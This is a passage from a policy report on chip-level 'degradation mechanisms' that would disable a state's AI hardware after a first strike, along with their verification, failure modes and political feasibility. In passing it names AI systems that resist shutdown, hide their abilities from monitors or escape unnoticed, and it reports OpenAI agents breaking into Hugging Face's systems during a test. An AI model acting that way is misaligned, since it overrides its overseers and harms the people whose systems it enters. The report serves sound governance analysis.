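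| Altered chips | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Sampling can therefore expose large-scale cheating but is likely to miss a few altered chips. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips in a production run of a million, inspectors would have to sample about 3 per cent of the devices, or about 30,000 instead of 1,000. If testing ruined the devices and each device cost $30,000, the bill would rise from $30 million to about $900 million.

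The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise any altered chip they test. If they recognised only one in ten, they would catch a state with 1,000 altered chips about 10 per cent of the time, not 63 per cent. This is a serious limitation, because Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem.

A design change would also be hard to hide from the factory's own staff. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that such changes normally need several layers of approval and that many employees would know about them. As a further test, Aarne and Petrie suggest paying outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the production process. They conclude that together, even if done imperfectly, all these measures would probably make the factory a harder target than other points in a chip's life.

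Tampering may be easier in the owner's data centre, because the owner has the chips there for years. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips there for signs of tampering. If a state had opened 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, examining 30 at random would reveal at least one opened chip about 96 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie also suggest tamper-resistant cameras and a log of when each chip was switched off, since an owner might power a chip down to work on it.

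If the chips needed regular licences to run, the rival could choose a few chips, ask the owner to let their licences lapse, and check whether the chips stopped working. This would test the shutdown but not the trigger, because nobody can fully rehearse detecting a real first strike.

Weapons are harder to check than data centres. A restricted chip in a drone reassures a rival only if the owner can't replace it with an unrestricted one when war begins. Petrie and colleagues say that preventing such a swap, and verifying that it is impossible, is a very difficult problem. The owner might keep a warehouse of unrestricted control boards, and an inspector who examined only the drones would find nothing wrong. Inspecting how the chip connects to the rest of the drone might show whether a swap was possible, but it would also reveal a good deal about the weapon to the rival.

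### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states may fail to agree even if each would be better off with fewer weapons.

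An inspector who checked the enclosures in a military data centre would also learn where the building was, how many chips it held and perhaps how its power supply worked, which could help an enemy plan an attack. Baker and colleagues think this risk is manageable, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider the models and code inside a data centre much more sensitive, because a rival could copy them. Petrie and colleagues warn that so much openness could even intensify the AI race by passing technology between competitors.

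Privacy-preserving checks would let a rival confirm a fact without seeing the evidence behind it. For example, a guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. For an automatic penalty, the statement might confirm only that the enclosure is intact, that the agreed rules are in force and that the current licence expires on a given date.

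A "trusted cluster" would allow more complicated checks, such as testing what a secret model can do. Baker and colleagues describe a small group of computers that both sides guard:

1. The rival supplies and secures the computers, so it knows that they will run the tests honestly.
2. The owner controls the surrounding room. It blocks cables and radio signals, and makes sure that nobody leaves with a storage device.
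3. The owner enters the model or data, and the computers run the agreed tests.
4. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the room, so very little secret information can leave with it.

Confidential computing does something similar inside a chip. The chip runs a program that both sides have read, using data that neither shows the other, and then signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

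The security features behind confidential computing have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. In 2024, people found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies.

Separate devices, such as power meters or taps on network cables, would avoid some of these problems. They can be much simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can take samples apart. But a monitoring device could hide equipment for spying or sabotage, so the owner would want to inspect it and limit what it could transmit.

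### Chips that nobody has declared

All these checks work only on data centres the rival knows about. The rival would also need evidence that there are no others, and Patell and Guest cite Harack and colleagues (2025) on how difficult such negative claims about AI are to verify. They think a rival might need to track large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

Checking that the mechanism covers everything is harder if even a small hidden system could matter. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as training a leading model. A first strike might require only running a finished model, perhaps on fewer chips for a few days. They acknowledge that even small-scale use of a leading model might be dangerous, which many of their methods could miss.

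Tracking chips from the start is easier than finding them later. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips (below 14 nanometres) in 2023. Inspectors could register chips as they left these factories, then check random samples until the owners destroyed the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the factories and some of their equipment too.

A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence will stop working without one, even in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest a version in which the owner grants its own licences but the rival can see how many it issues. The rival would then know roughly how many restricted chips were running, wherever they were, but couldn't stop them. The remaining danger would come from chips that never had the mechanism and those whose owner had defeated it.

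Older chips are probably the largest gap in coverage. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, after which some chips could be sent back to have the mechanism added. They expect the census to cover most of the stock because a few multinational companies hold most of these chips in a limited number of large data centres. But they recognise that a government could press companies to falsify their records.

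Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. If a census missed even 1 per cent of these, about 40,000 chips would be missing from the register, enough for several clusters of the size Baker and colleagues count as large. Replacing all 4 million with new chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. The unregistered chips would become less useful for the most advanced AI as they aged, but they might still run a small model built for one military task.

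A state could also report chips as lost and send them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie point out that this is believable only while some chips really go missing, so better record-keeping would make the excuse harder to use. They would probably exempt gaming cards, even though the best of them are almost as powerful as data-centre chips. They expect that intelligence agencies would notice a government using enough gaming cards to matter.

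If tracking failed, a rival could look for the data centre itself. Satellite images, heat, electricity use and equipment suppliers' records might reveal one. But a state could build it underground, under water or inside an ordinary factory, or divide the work among many smaller sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the leading models. If it does, the large sites that inspectors look for may become less necessary within a decade.

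A project may be harder to keep secret from the people working on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 OpenAI contributors listed for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts probably exclude the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, rewards for reporting violations, and interviews that might expose inconsistent stories. National intelligence agencies would also investigate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from such agencies.

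These methods need little new technology, but a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI does more of the engineering. Employees of a military project would also be reporting their own country's secrets to its main rival. An agreement could make this legal, but many would probably still see it as treason.

### New systems without the mechanism

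Even a complete inventory would eventually go out of date. A state could put the mechanism in all its current AI systems and weapons, then build new ones without it. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. The old systems could help develop their replacements, so the change might be quick.

Building new chips would take longer than training new models. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no device can stop a state that makes its own chips from leaving the mechanism out of future ones. But the state would need time to build up a stock, and its rivals could respond in the meantime. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and governments could deliberately preserve that situation.

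One reason to put the mechanism in the chip, and not only in the model, is that any new model running on a restricted chip will stop when the chip does.

Patell and Guest consider an AI system that would help build a successor only if the successor had the same restrictions. Developers would have to make this behaviour last for many generations, when they can't yet reliably control a single one. They would also have to make the system resist later changes to its goals, although they may need to make such changes to correct a dangerous mistake.

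Some replacements might be non-AI weapons that AI helped invent and that run on ordinary computers. Patell and Guest note that a promise covering every such invention might also rule out much useful research.

They also suggest that building unrestricted AI should itself trigger the mechanism. If the United States were caught building AI systems without the mechanism, its existing assets would degrade. The main advantage is that the penalty would come while the state was still preparing, which might prevent an attack altogether.

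However, this trigger would not help a rival find a secret project, and the penalty would shrink as the project advanced. Suppose the state would lose 12 if its existing systems were disabled and gain 10 from domination, as in the earlier game. If secret replacements could already do three-quarters of the existing systems' work, the loss would fall to 3, too little to deter an attack. Triggering the mechanism at that stage could make matters worse, because it would disable the restricted systems and leave the unrestricted ones running.

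It would also be hard to define what counts as building an unrestricted system. A university might train a model on old chips, or a company might test a prototype before adding the mechanism. Under a broad definition, a civilian's mistake could disable military computers, while a narrow definition would be easy to avoid. Much of the evidence would come from spies, informants and satellite images. People would have to judge that evidence, and the rival would often be the one making the accusation.

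A gradual response would suit such uncertain evidence better. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list options ranging from a request for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. An automatic trigger makes more sense for events a sensor can detect directly, such as someone breaking the lock that limits a factory's machines to the approved design.

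### How ready the tools are

Ansari's April 2026 review gives some idea of how much of this states could do now. It rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because their versions differ.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspection, basic power monitoring |
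| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Joint control of training runs by several governments |

Ansari then compares these ratings with the needs of domestic regulators, pairs of states, treaty bodies and companies acting voluntarily. Domestic regulators can rely largely on tools that already exist or soon could, but the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are generally the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception. It is central to a treaty and ready now, but it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The ratings are Ansari's judgements based on published work, so secret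 research may be further ahead.

Some of the checks on an automatic penalty are therefore closer to use than the mechanism itself. States could start registering chips and practising inspections before anyone had finished designing an off-switch. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, but they think a state could probably still get around the technical checks until much more research has been done. Checks that rely on people could begin sooner.

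Ansari also warns that time may be short. Requiring a mechanism in nearly all advanced chips is feasible only while a few companies make them, and in Ansari's rough scenarios that period ends between about 2032 and 2036. The development and deployment times Ansari cites total five and a half to eight years, so work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

Ansari argues that states should not wait for perfect protection against tampering, which would take longer and may be impossible. A company trying to avoid a rule would mostly attack a chip's software. A well-funded criminal group might also extract secret keys or disrupt the chip's voltage. A state could edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari sees more danger in the possibility that a state might corrupt the design or the factory,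 which would affect every chip in a production run.

Ansari proposes a standard under which cheating costs companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and a state that tampers with its own chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Ansari compares this with the IAEA, which can't physically prevent a government from misusing nuclear material but tries to make sure that others find out.

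This is a sensible standard for peacetime, but evidence is useful only if it arrives before the attack. A chip is ready to use as soon as its mechanism is bypassed, whereas diverted nuclear material must still be made into a bomb. Suppose 20 technicians worked around the clock and each needed an hour per chip to open the enclosure and bypass the mechanism. They could free 10,000 chips in about three weeks. Weekly inspections would have a good chance of catching this work in progress, but quarterly inspections might come after the war had started.

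The rival would therefore want an enclosure that disabled the chip when opened, even if it sometimes failed. If it ruined nine chips out of ten, the state would have to open 100,000 to free 10,000. That would take the same technicians about seven months and give inspectors many more chances to catch them.

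## What if it fires by mistake or is turned against its owner?

An automatic degradation mechanism might wait decades for an event that never happens, so most of its firings would probably be mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching a first strike, and the mechanism has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a false trigger. Over 1,000 years we would expect one real firing and ten false ones. The chance of at least one false trigger would be about 10 per cent over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 26 per cent over 30 years.

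Effective deterrence makes this proportion look even worse. If the mechanism cut the yearly chance of a first strike to 1 in 10,000, then 100 of every 101 firings would be false, even though the device was no less reliable. The important factors for the owner are how often false triggers happen and how much damage each one does.

Nobody knows the true rate, but the history of nuclear warning systems suggests that 1 in 100 a year may be optimistic. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. A faulty computer chip produced similar warnings in June 1980, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles. These systems were built to detect an enemy's attack, not their owner's, but a degradation mechanism might use similar sensors. In all three cases people realised the warning was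 false before anyone launched a weapon, but an automatic mechanism might already have fired.

### The price of a heavier penalty

In the earlier game, a penalty of 12 deterred a leader that valued domination at 10. A restrained leader would never attack, but a false trigger could still impose the penalty on it. With a 10 per cent chance of one false trigger during the life of the commitment, its expected loss from a false trigger is 1.2. It would lose 5 in a preventive war, so the mechanism is worth having only if it reduces the chance of war by more than 24 percentage points.

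If AI made domination so valuable that only a penalty of 50 would deter an attack, the expected loss from a false trigger would rise to 5. That would cancel the benefit of preventing a war, even if the war were otherwise certain. A heavier penalty also gives an enemy more reason to fake the trigger, so false triggers may also become more likely.

### Making mistakes less costly

Patell and Guest suggest that the mechanism could lock assets for a limited time instead of destroying them. A shorter lock does less harm after a false trigger but weakens the deterrent, unless the length of the lock depends on what investigators find.

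Suppose the mechanism locks the data centres for a week, and the owner loses 1. The lock then becomes permanent, raising the total loss to 12, unless investigators conclude that no first strike took place. If they clear the owner after nine out of ten false triggers, the average loss from a false trigger is 2.1 instead of 12. If they also wrongly clear one real attacker in ten, an attacker's expected loss is 10.9, still more than the 10 it gains from domination. But if they wrongly clear one in five, the expected loss falls to 9.8, which is too small to deter an attack.

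Another weakness of a lock that always expires is that an aggressive state can wait for its assets to come back. Patell and Guest see the same weakness in escrow. If the attack has already succeeded, the state may have little need of the assets in the meantime.

Gradual reduction gives people time to notice an error before the damage is complete, but it gives an attacker the same time. Suppose computing power falls steadily from full to nothing over ten hours. If investigators recognise a false trigger after two hours, the owner has lost only a fifth of its capacity. But an attack that needed three hours of computing at full power would still finish in about three hours and 40 minutes.

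Using several sensors can reduce errors without such a delay. In the table, each of three sensors has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting an attack during a suspicious event and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real one. All the figures are illustrative.

| Reports needed to fire | False triggers, if errors are independent | False triggers, if a tenth of errors affect all three sensors | Real attacks detected | Expected penalty (m = 12) |
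|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 2.8% | 99.9% | 12.0 |
| Two | 0.03% | 0.12% | 97% | 11.7 |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 73% | 8.7 |

Requiring reports from two sensors is better in both respects than relying on one. Requiring all three makes the mechanism miss so many attacks that the expected penalty falls below 10. It also adds very little protection against false triggers if the sensors can fail together, for instance because they run the same software. A shared fault would raise the chance of a false trigger from one in a million to one in 1,000. An enemy that had studied all three sensors could cause a false trigger on purpose.

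### Who could call it off?

An override would let someone cancel the penalty after a mistake, but an attacker might also get it cancelled. If the chance of an attacker succeeding is o, the expected penalty falls from m to (1 − o) × m. With a penalty of 12 and a gain of 10, the promise is believable only if o is at most one in six. A penalty of 20 would raise that limit to one in two, but would make any uncorrected mistake more harmful.

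The value of o depends on who holds the override. An owner that had just launched a first strike would almost certainly use its own override, so the promise would be worthless. If the override needs the rival's consent, an attacker is unlikely to get it, but so is an innocent owner whose rival faked the trigger. Even an honest rival might demand something in return for its consent. A neutral panel falls between these two cases, since the attacker could threaten its members.

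Patell and Guest leave open whether a mechanism should have an override, which they compare to the Security Council's power to stop the snapback of sanctions on Iran. An override that took 48 hours to work would be a partial solution, because the mechanism could still disrupt a short attack and a mistaken lock would end after two days. The delay helps only if the lock stops the attack. If the penalty is meant to punish the owner afterwards, the owner could wait two days and cancel it.

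### Faking the trigger to disarm the owner

False triggers would probably happen more often in a crisis, when forces are moving and both sides may be jamming signals. Some would be deliberate. An enemy could fake the trigger shortly before its own attack so that the mechanism disarms the owner.

In the worst case, the mechanism could cause the war it was supposed to prevent. In the earlier game, a rival that saw a one-in-twenty chance of domination expected to lose 2.5 by waiting and 5 by fighting, so it waited. Suppose a successful fake would cut the rival's cost of war from 5 to 1. If the rival thought a fake had an 80 per cent chance of success, it would expect to lose only 1.8 by fighting, so it would attack. It would do the same at any chance above about 63 per cent. A rival could therefore believe the owner's promise completely and still be more tempted to attack than before.

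Requiring digitally signed messages, as described earlier, would make the trigger harder to fake. The owner could also keep its nuclear forces outside the mechanism. The owner could then still retaliate after a false trigger, and a rival that attacked would still risk severe damage.

Both states could also install the mechanism. A rival that faked the trigger and then attacked would set off its own penalty, if its own mechanism worked. Patell and Guest focus on what the United States could do alone, but they suggest that several countries acting together might have stronger mechanisms available.

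### Striking with everything at once

An owner that expects to lose its computers soon after it attacks has a reason to make its first strike as large as possible. A fixed penalty strengthens that reason because it is the same however large the attack is. Suppose a limited strike would gain the owner 13 and an all-out attack 14. With a penalty of 12 for either, the owner would net 1 from the limited strike and 2 from the all-out attack. If the penalty for an all-out attack were 20 and the penalty for a limited strike stayed at 12, the owner would do better with the limited strike.

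Patell and Guest's definition of a first strike avoids part of this problem because it covers only disarming attacks. A limited strike would not set off the mechanism, so an owner that wanted only a limited strike would have no reason to escalate. But sensors would have to distinguish a limited strike from a disarming one early in the attack, and an owner might carry out a disarming strike as a series of smaller ones.

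The same pressure could affect an owner that had no plans to attack. Suppose a false trigger during a crisis began to shut down its systems over ten hours. Its leaders would have to consider that an enemy might have caused the shutdown and be about to attack. They would then have a few hours to use their best weapons or lose them. An instant lock would remove this temptation, but also the time to correct the mistake. Gradual reduction is therefore safer for an owner in peacetime but possibly more dangerous in a crisis.

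### Losing defence along with offence

The computers that help to plan an attack may also guide interceptors, protect networks from hackers and keep supplies moving. If the owner had launched a first strike, losing these computers would expose it to a counterattack, which makes the penalty a stronger deterrent. After a false trigger, the same loss would expose a country that had done nothing wrong, and a third state outside the agreement might choose that moment to attack it or one of its allies.

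To limit the harm if it fires by mistake or is turned against its owner, a mechanism could exempt defensive systems and cover only those that matter most for a first strike. A restriction need not be complete to affect a rival's decisions. But the owner could easily abuse the exemption by moving its attack planning onto the exempt machines. Some defences, such as missile shields, also help an attacker.

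A narrower exemption could apply to programs instead of machines. The chips would keep running defensive software that both sides had approved, and nothing else. This would suit an interceptor's guidance system better than cyber defence, where a program that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. The owner would also have to show its defensive software to its rival.

### Pressure from whoever holds the keys

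If a chip needs regular licences, the people who sign them can refuse for reasons unrelated to a first strike. A signer might demand lower tariffs or an end to arms sales before approving the next renewal. If the owner would lose 12 without its chips, it might concede almost that much to keep them running. The signer doesn't need to make the threat openly, because the owner knows how much a refusal would harm it.

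One of Petrie's security goals is to prevent anyone from using the embedded off-switch to block legitimate use of the chips. The circuits cannot guarantee this alone, since they accept any valid signature and respond the same way to a missing one, whatever the reason. Petrie's protections for the keys include a quorum of signers, tamper-resistant storage, and separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key could unlock only part of the stock.

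Separate keys could also limit blackmail, though Petrie does not propose them for that purpose. Suppose each of ten signers controlled the licences for a tenth of the owner's chips. One signer alone could inflict a loss of only 1.2 on the owner, while all ten together could still impose the full penalty of 12. But each signer the owner won over would keep a tenth of the chips running. With two friendly signers, the penalty would fall to 9.6, which is too little to deter the attack.

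Losing the keys would be as serious as misusing them. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every signing key, the chips would stop permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another place from which the keys could be stolen.

Requiring the rival's signature creates a related problem. The owner's chips would stop if a first strike left the rival unable to sign, but also if an earthquake or a third country's attack did. The owner would then lose its computers because of a disaster it did not cause.

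To guard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie mainly propose requiring agreement among several states and guaranteeing a baseline of permitted uses, which they liken to a bill of rights. Both measures reduce a signer's power to blackmail the owner, but they also reduce the penalty that the signers could impose after a real attack.

Patell and Guest raise a different worry about coercion, which applies before anyone has installed a mechanism. A state that cannot bind itself can refuse a demand for a binding promise by saying it could not make one. Once the technology exists, the state loses that excuse, and adversaries may press for promises that go well beyond respect for their sovereignty. Patell and Guest therefore want researchers to concentrate on mechanisms that suit reasonable demands. A weapon that switches off over foreign territory is a better fit than a general off-switch, which a rival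 could use to back almost any demand.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025, the mere suspicion that a foreign power might hold such a switch caused a public dispute over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. The United States effectively banned its sale there in April and reversed the decision in July.

On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, according to Fortune (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes an English version of the notice. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and added that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice included no technical evidence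 that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In August it published a longer statement arguing that chips should never have such features. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the device, and Nvidia argues that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

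Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for work related to government or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

China applied a similar distinction to the more powerful H200 in 2026. The Decoder (2026) reported in January that Beijing planned to let companies buy the chip for commercial use but bar the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from doing so over security concerns. Edwards (2026) reported in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips after weeks of uncertainty* that China approved the import of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent later that month. Even so, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast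 for the May-to-July quarter.

Security was probably not Beijing's only motive. The Decoder thought that protecting Chinese chipmakers took priority, and American licensing rules also held back sales. But a government that wanted only to protect domestic industry would have little reason to treat the army differently from an online retailer. China's distinction between the two is what one would expect if it could tolerate losing some commercial computing but not military computing.

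American efforts to track chips have continued. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. In July 2026, Beijing denounced a move to add this bill and two other export-control measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

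On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool to help detect smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A foreign buyer that already suspects a hidden kill switch is unlikely to be reassured by a tracker or monitoring software, even though neither is a kill switch.

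Supporters of hardware commitments can fairly reply that Nvidia's statement is mostly about switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas a state would choose to install a degradation mechanism and could examine its design. But the state would still have to make sure that the hardware did not contain a second, secret switch. China could not get that assurance from Nvidia's word, and a state would have even more reason for doubt if its rival had helped to build the mechanism.

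## Would governments accept such a mechanism, and what are the alternatives?

Some American legislators have proposed bills to ensure that somebody can slow or stop a powerful AI system in an emergency. As noted earlier, such powers would do little to reassure a foreign rival, but the bills show how much interference with AI the country's politicians are currently willing to consider.

### Kill switches for companies

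The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill from Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. As drafted, it covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for instance through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

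The department could issue an order after a "covered incident", which has to happen outside testing. A system would cause one by resisting a lawful order to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The emergency procedure has four steps:

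1. The secretary of homeland security consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and decides whether a covered incident has occurred.
2. If so, the secretary orders a proportionate response, which can range from suspending particular users to shutting down the whole system.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and carries out the order. The department then checks that it has done so, by inspection if necessary.
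4. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. If it gets no answer within five days, the request has failed. It can also go to a federal appeals court.

The department would also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as throttling a system or moving its work to an earlier version. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

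Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. That looks difficult, since *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked a similar bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy in September. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump threatened before the election to veto their legislation.

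The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. This does not show support for a commitment to China. The bill is meant for AI that disobeys its operator, whereas a first strike would involve AI doing what its operator wanted, so it might not count as a covered incident. Even the Hugging Face breach in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, may not count as one, because it began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill would also exclude systems that the armed forces built for their own use.

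Bill Gates objects that people can still shut down today's AI systems, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. This objection matters less for a promise between states, because a rival state already assumes that the owner can turn its systems off but doubts that the owner would want to.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a switch can act on hardware, software or network connections, and that its effect can be narrow or broad at each level. For example, someone could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Blocking a network address might stop a malicious customer, but stopping an AI agent that had escaped unnoticed might require several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive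 measure that would stop it, and contact whoever controlled that measure. The designers of an automatic mechanism would have to settle all of this in advance.

### Security features on exported chips

Congress has moved closer to requiring security features on AI chips that American companies sell abroad. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 8 December, the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export measures, and Congress was reportedly on track to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,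 Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

A June version of the chip-security text, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require that, within a year, exported AI chips have a reliable way to reveal whether they have been illegally diverted. Regular inspections, signed statements from a trusted company and signals exchanged with a landmark server would all count. The text states that nothing in it directs the government to require features that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and it places no requirements on chips inside the United States.

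A commitment to a rival would need almost the reverse, a mechanism that covers American chips at home and can hinder them. The June text would not ban kill switches, but its supporters evidently did not want to appear to be asking for one. China's reaction to the H20 gives American chipmakers a commercial reason to agree with them.

### Why the United States would probably refuse

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept an automatic degradation mechanism today. But they reject the objection that accepting one would concede too much to adversaries, because they see restraint as serving American interests. In their view, the mechanism makes sense if Americans value avoiding the risk of preventive war more than being able to threaten other countries' survival.

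This is a good answer to the objection that the commitment is too generous, but it doesn't settle how much the country should give up. A president could accept the argument and still refuse a device that a faulty sensor or an enemy might set off. If the commitment were a treaty, it would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

Patell and Guest say two things would have to change. Restraint would have to become much more valuable than it is now, or at least seem so to the government, probably because preventive war seemed close. Researchers would also have to study the consequences more fully. Patell and Guest consider restraint plausible enough to compare with other strategies, but they don't claim it is the best one.

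The first of these conditions creates a timing problem. Governments might become willing only during a crisis, with a few months to act, but the estimates Ansari cites imply that hardware mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If nobody had started work on them before the crisis, the United States could offer only a crude device, such as a switch on a data centre's power supply, or an arrangement that needed no new hardware.

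### Chips held abroad

Escrow, the forfeitable deposit mentioned earlier, is one such arrangement. Patell and Guest suggest depositing computing power. The United States would put a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips make a better deposit than money because their owner can keep using them while they are abroad. They could stay there indefinitely, so an aggressive state could not just wait to get them back. Alternatively, the agreement could require the deposit to be returned a fixed time after the United States reached some milestone in AI, which would give its rivals a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate.

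Escrow replaces the sensors and decision rule of automatic degradation with a foreign government. A government can weigh confusing evidence about who attacked whom, and a faulty circuit can't make it act by mistake. But an attacker can threaten it, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the host government could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

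A deposit large enough to deter an attack may be too large for American politicians to accept. The rival would also want to know how many chips the United States had at home. Suppose the United States owned a million chips and put 300,000 of them abroad. It could still launch an attack with the other 700,000, and if it secretly built 300,000 more, it could give up the deposit and have a million chips again. Escrow therefore requires counting chips, although it avoids the need to verify a mechanism inside each one.

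The host would gain power over the United States too. It could cut off access during a trade dispute, much as a signer could refuse to renew a licence, and it might try to steal the models running in its territory.

### Political restraint

A state could also try to make its promise believable through laws, appointments and published rules. Patell and Guest note that researchers at the think tanks CSIS and RAND, including Lonergan and Jensen (2026) and Mazarr (2026), have discussed restraint and related ideas in shorter works. Patell and Guest propose a package of measures that need no major technical breakthrough.

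One alternative is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. The government could require a public process for any change to this rule. It could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of caring about sovereignty, and adopt a formal policy against first strikes.

Other measures would reduce secrecy. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons projects in special access programmes, and the defense secretary can waive some of the usual reporting so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about a project. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest tightening the rules on covert action, which let a president limit notice to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing that limit.

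Congress could also demand to be consulted before an attack. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution, which governs such cases, requires a report within 48 hours and an end to the fighting within 60 days. A disarming strike could be over before the report was due, so Congress could influence the decision only if it were consulted beforehand.

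These measures are much easier to adopt than a device that disables weapons, but also easier to reverse. A later government could replace the officials, rewrite the specification or interpret the law differently. Some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were in development. Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be.

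Unlike any device, regular talks give a government a chance to find out whether its rival feels reassured or is considering preventive war, while there is still time to offer more.

### An enforced balance of capability

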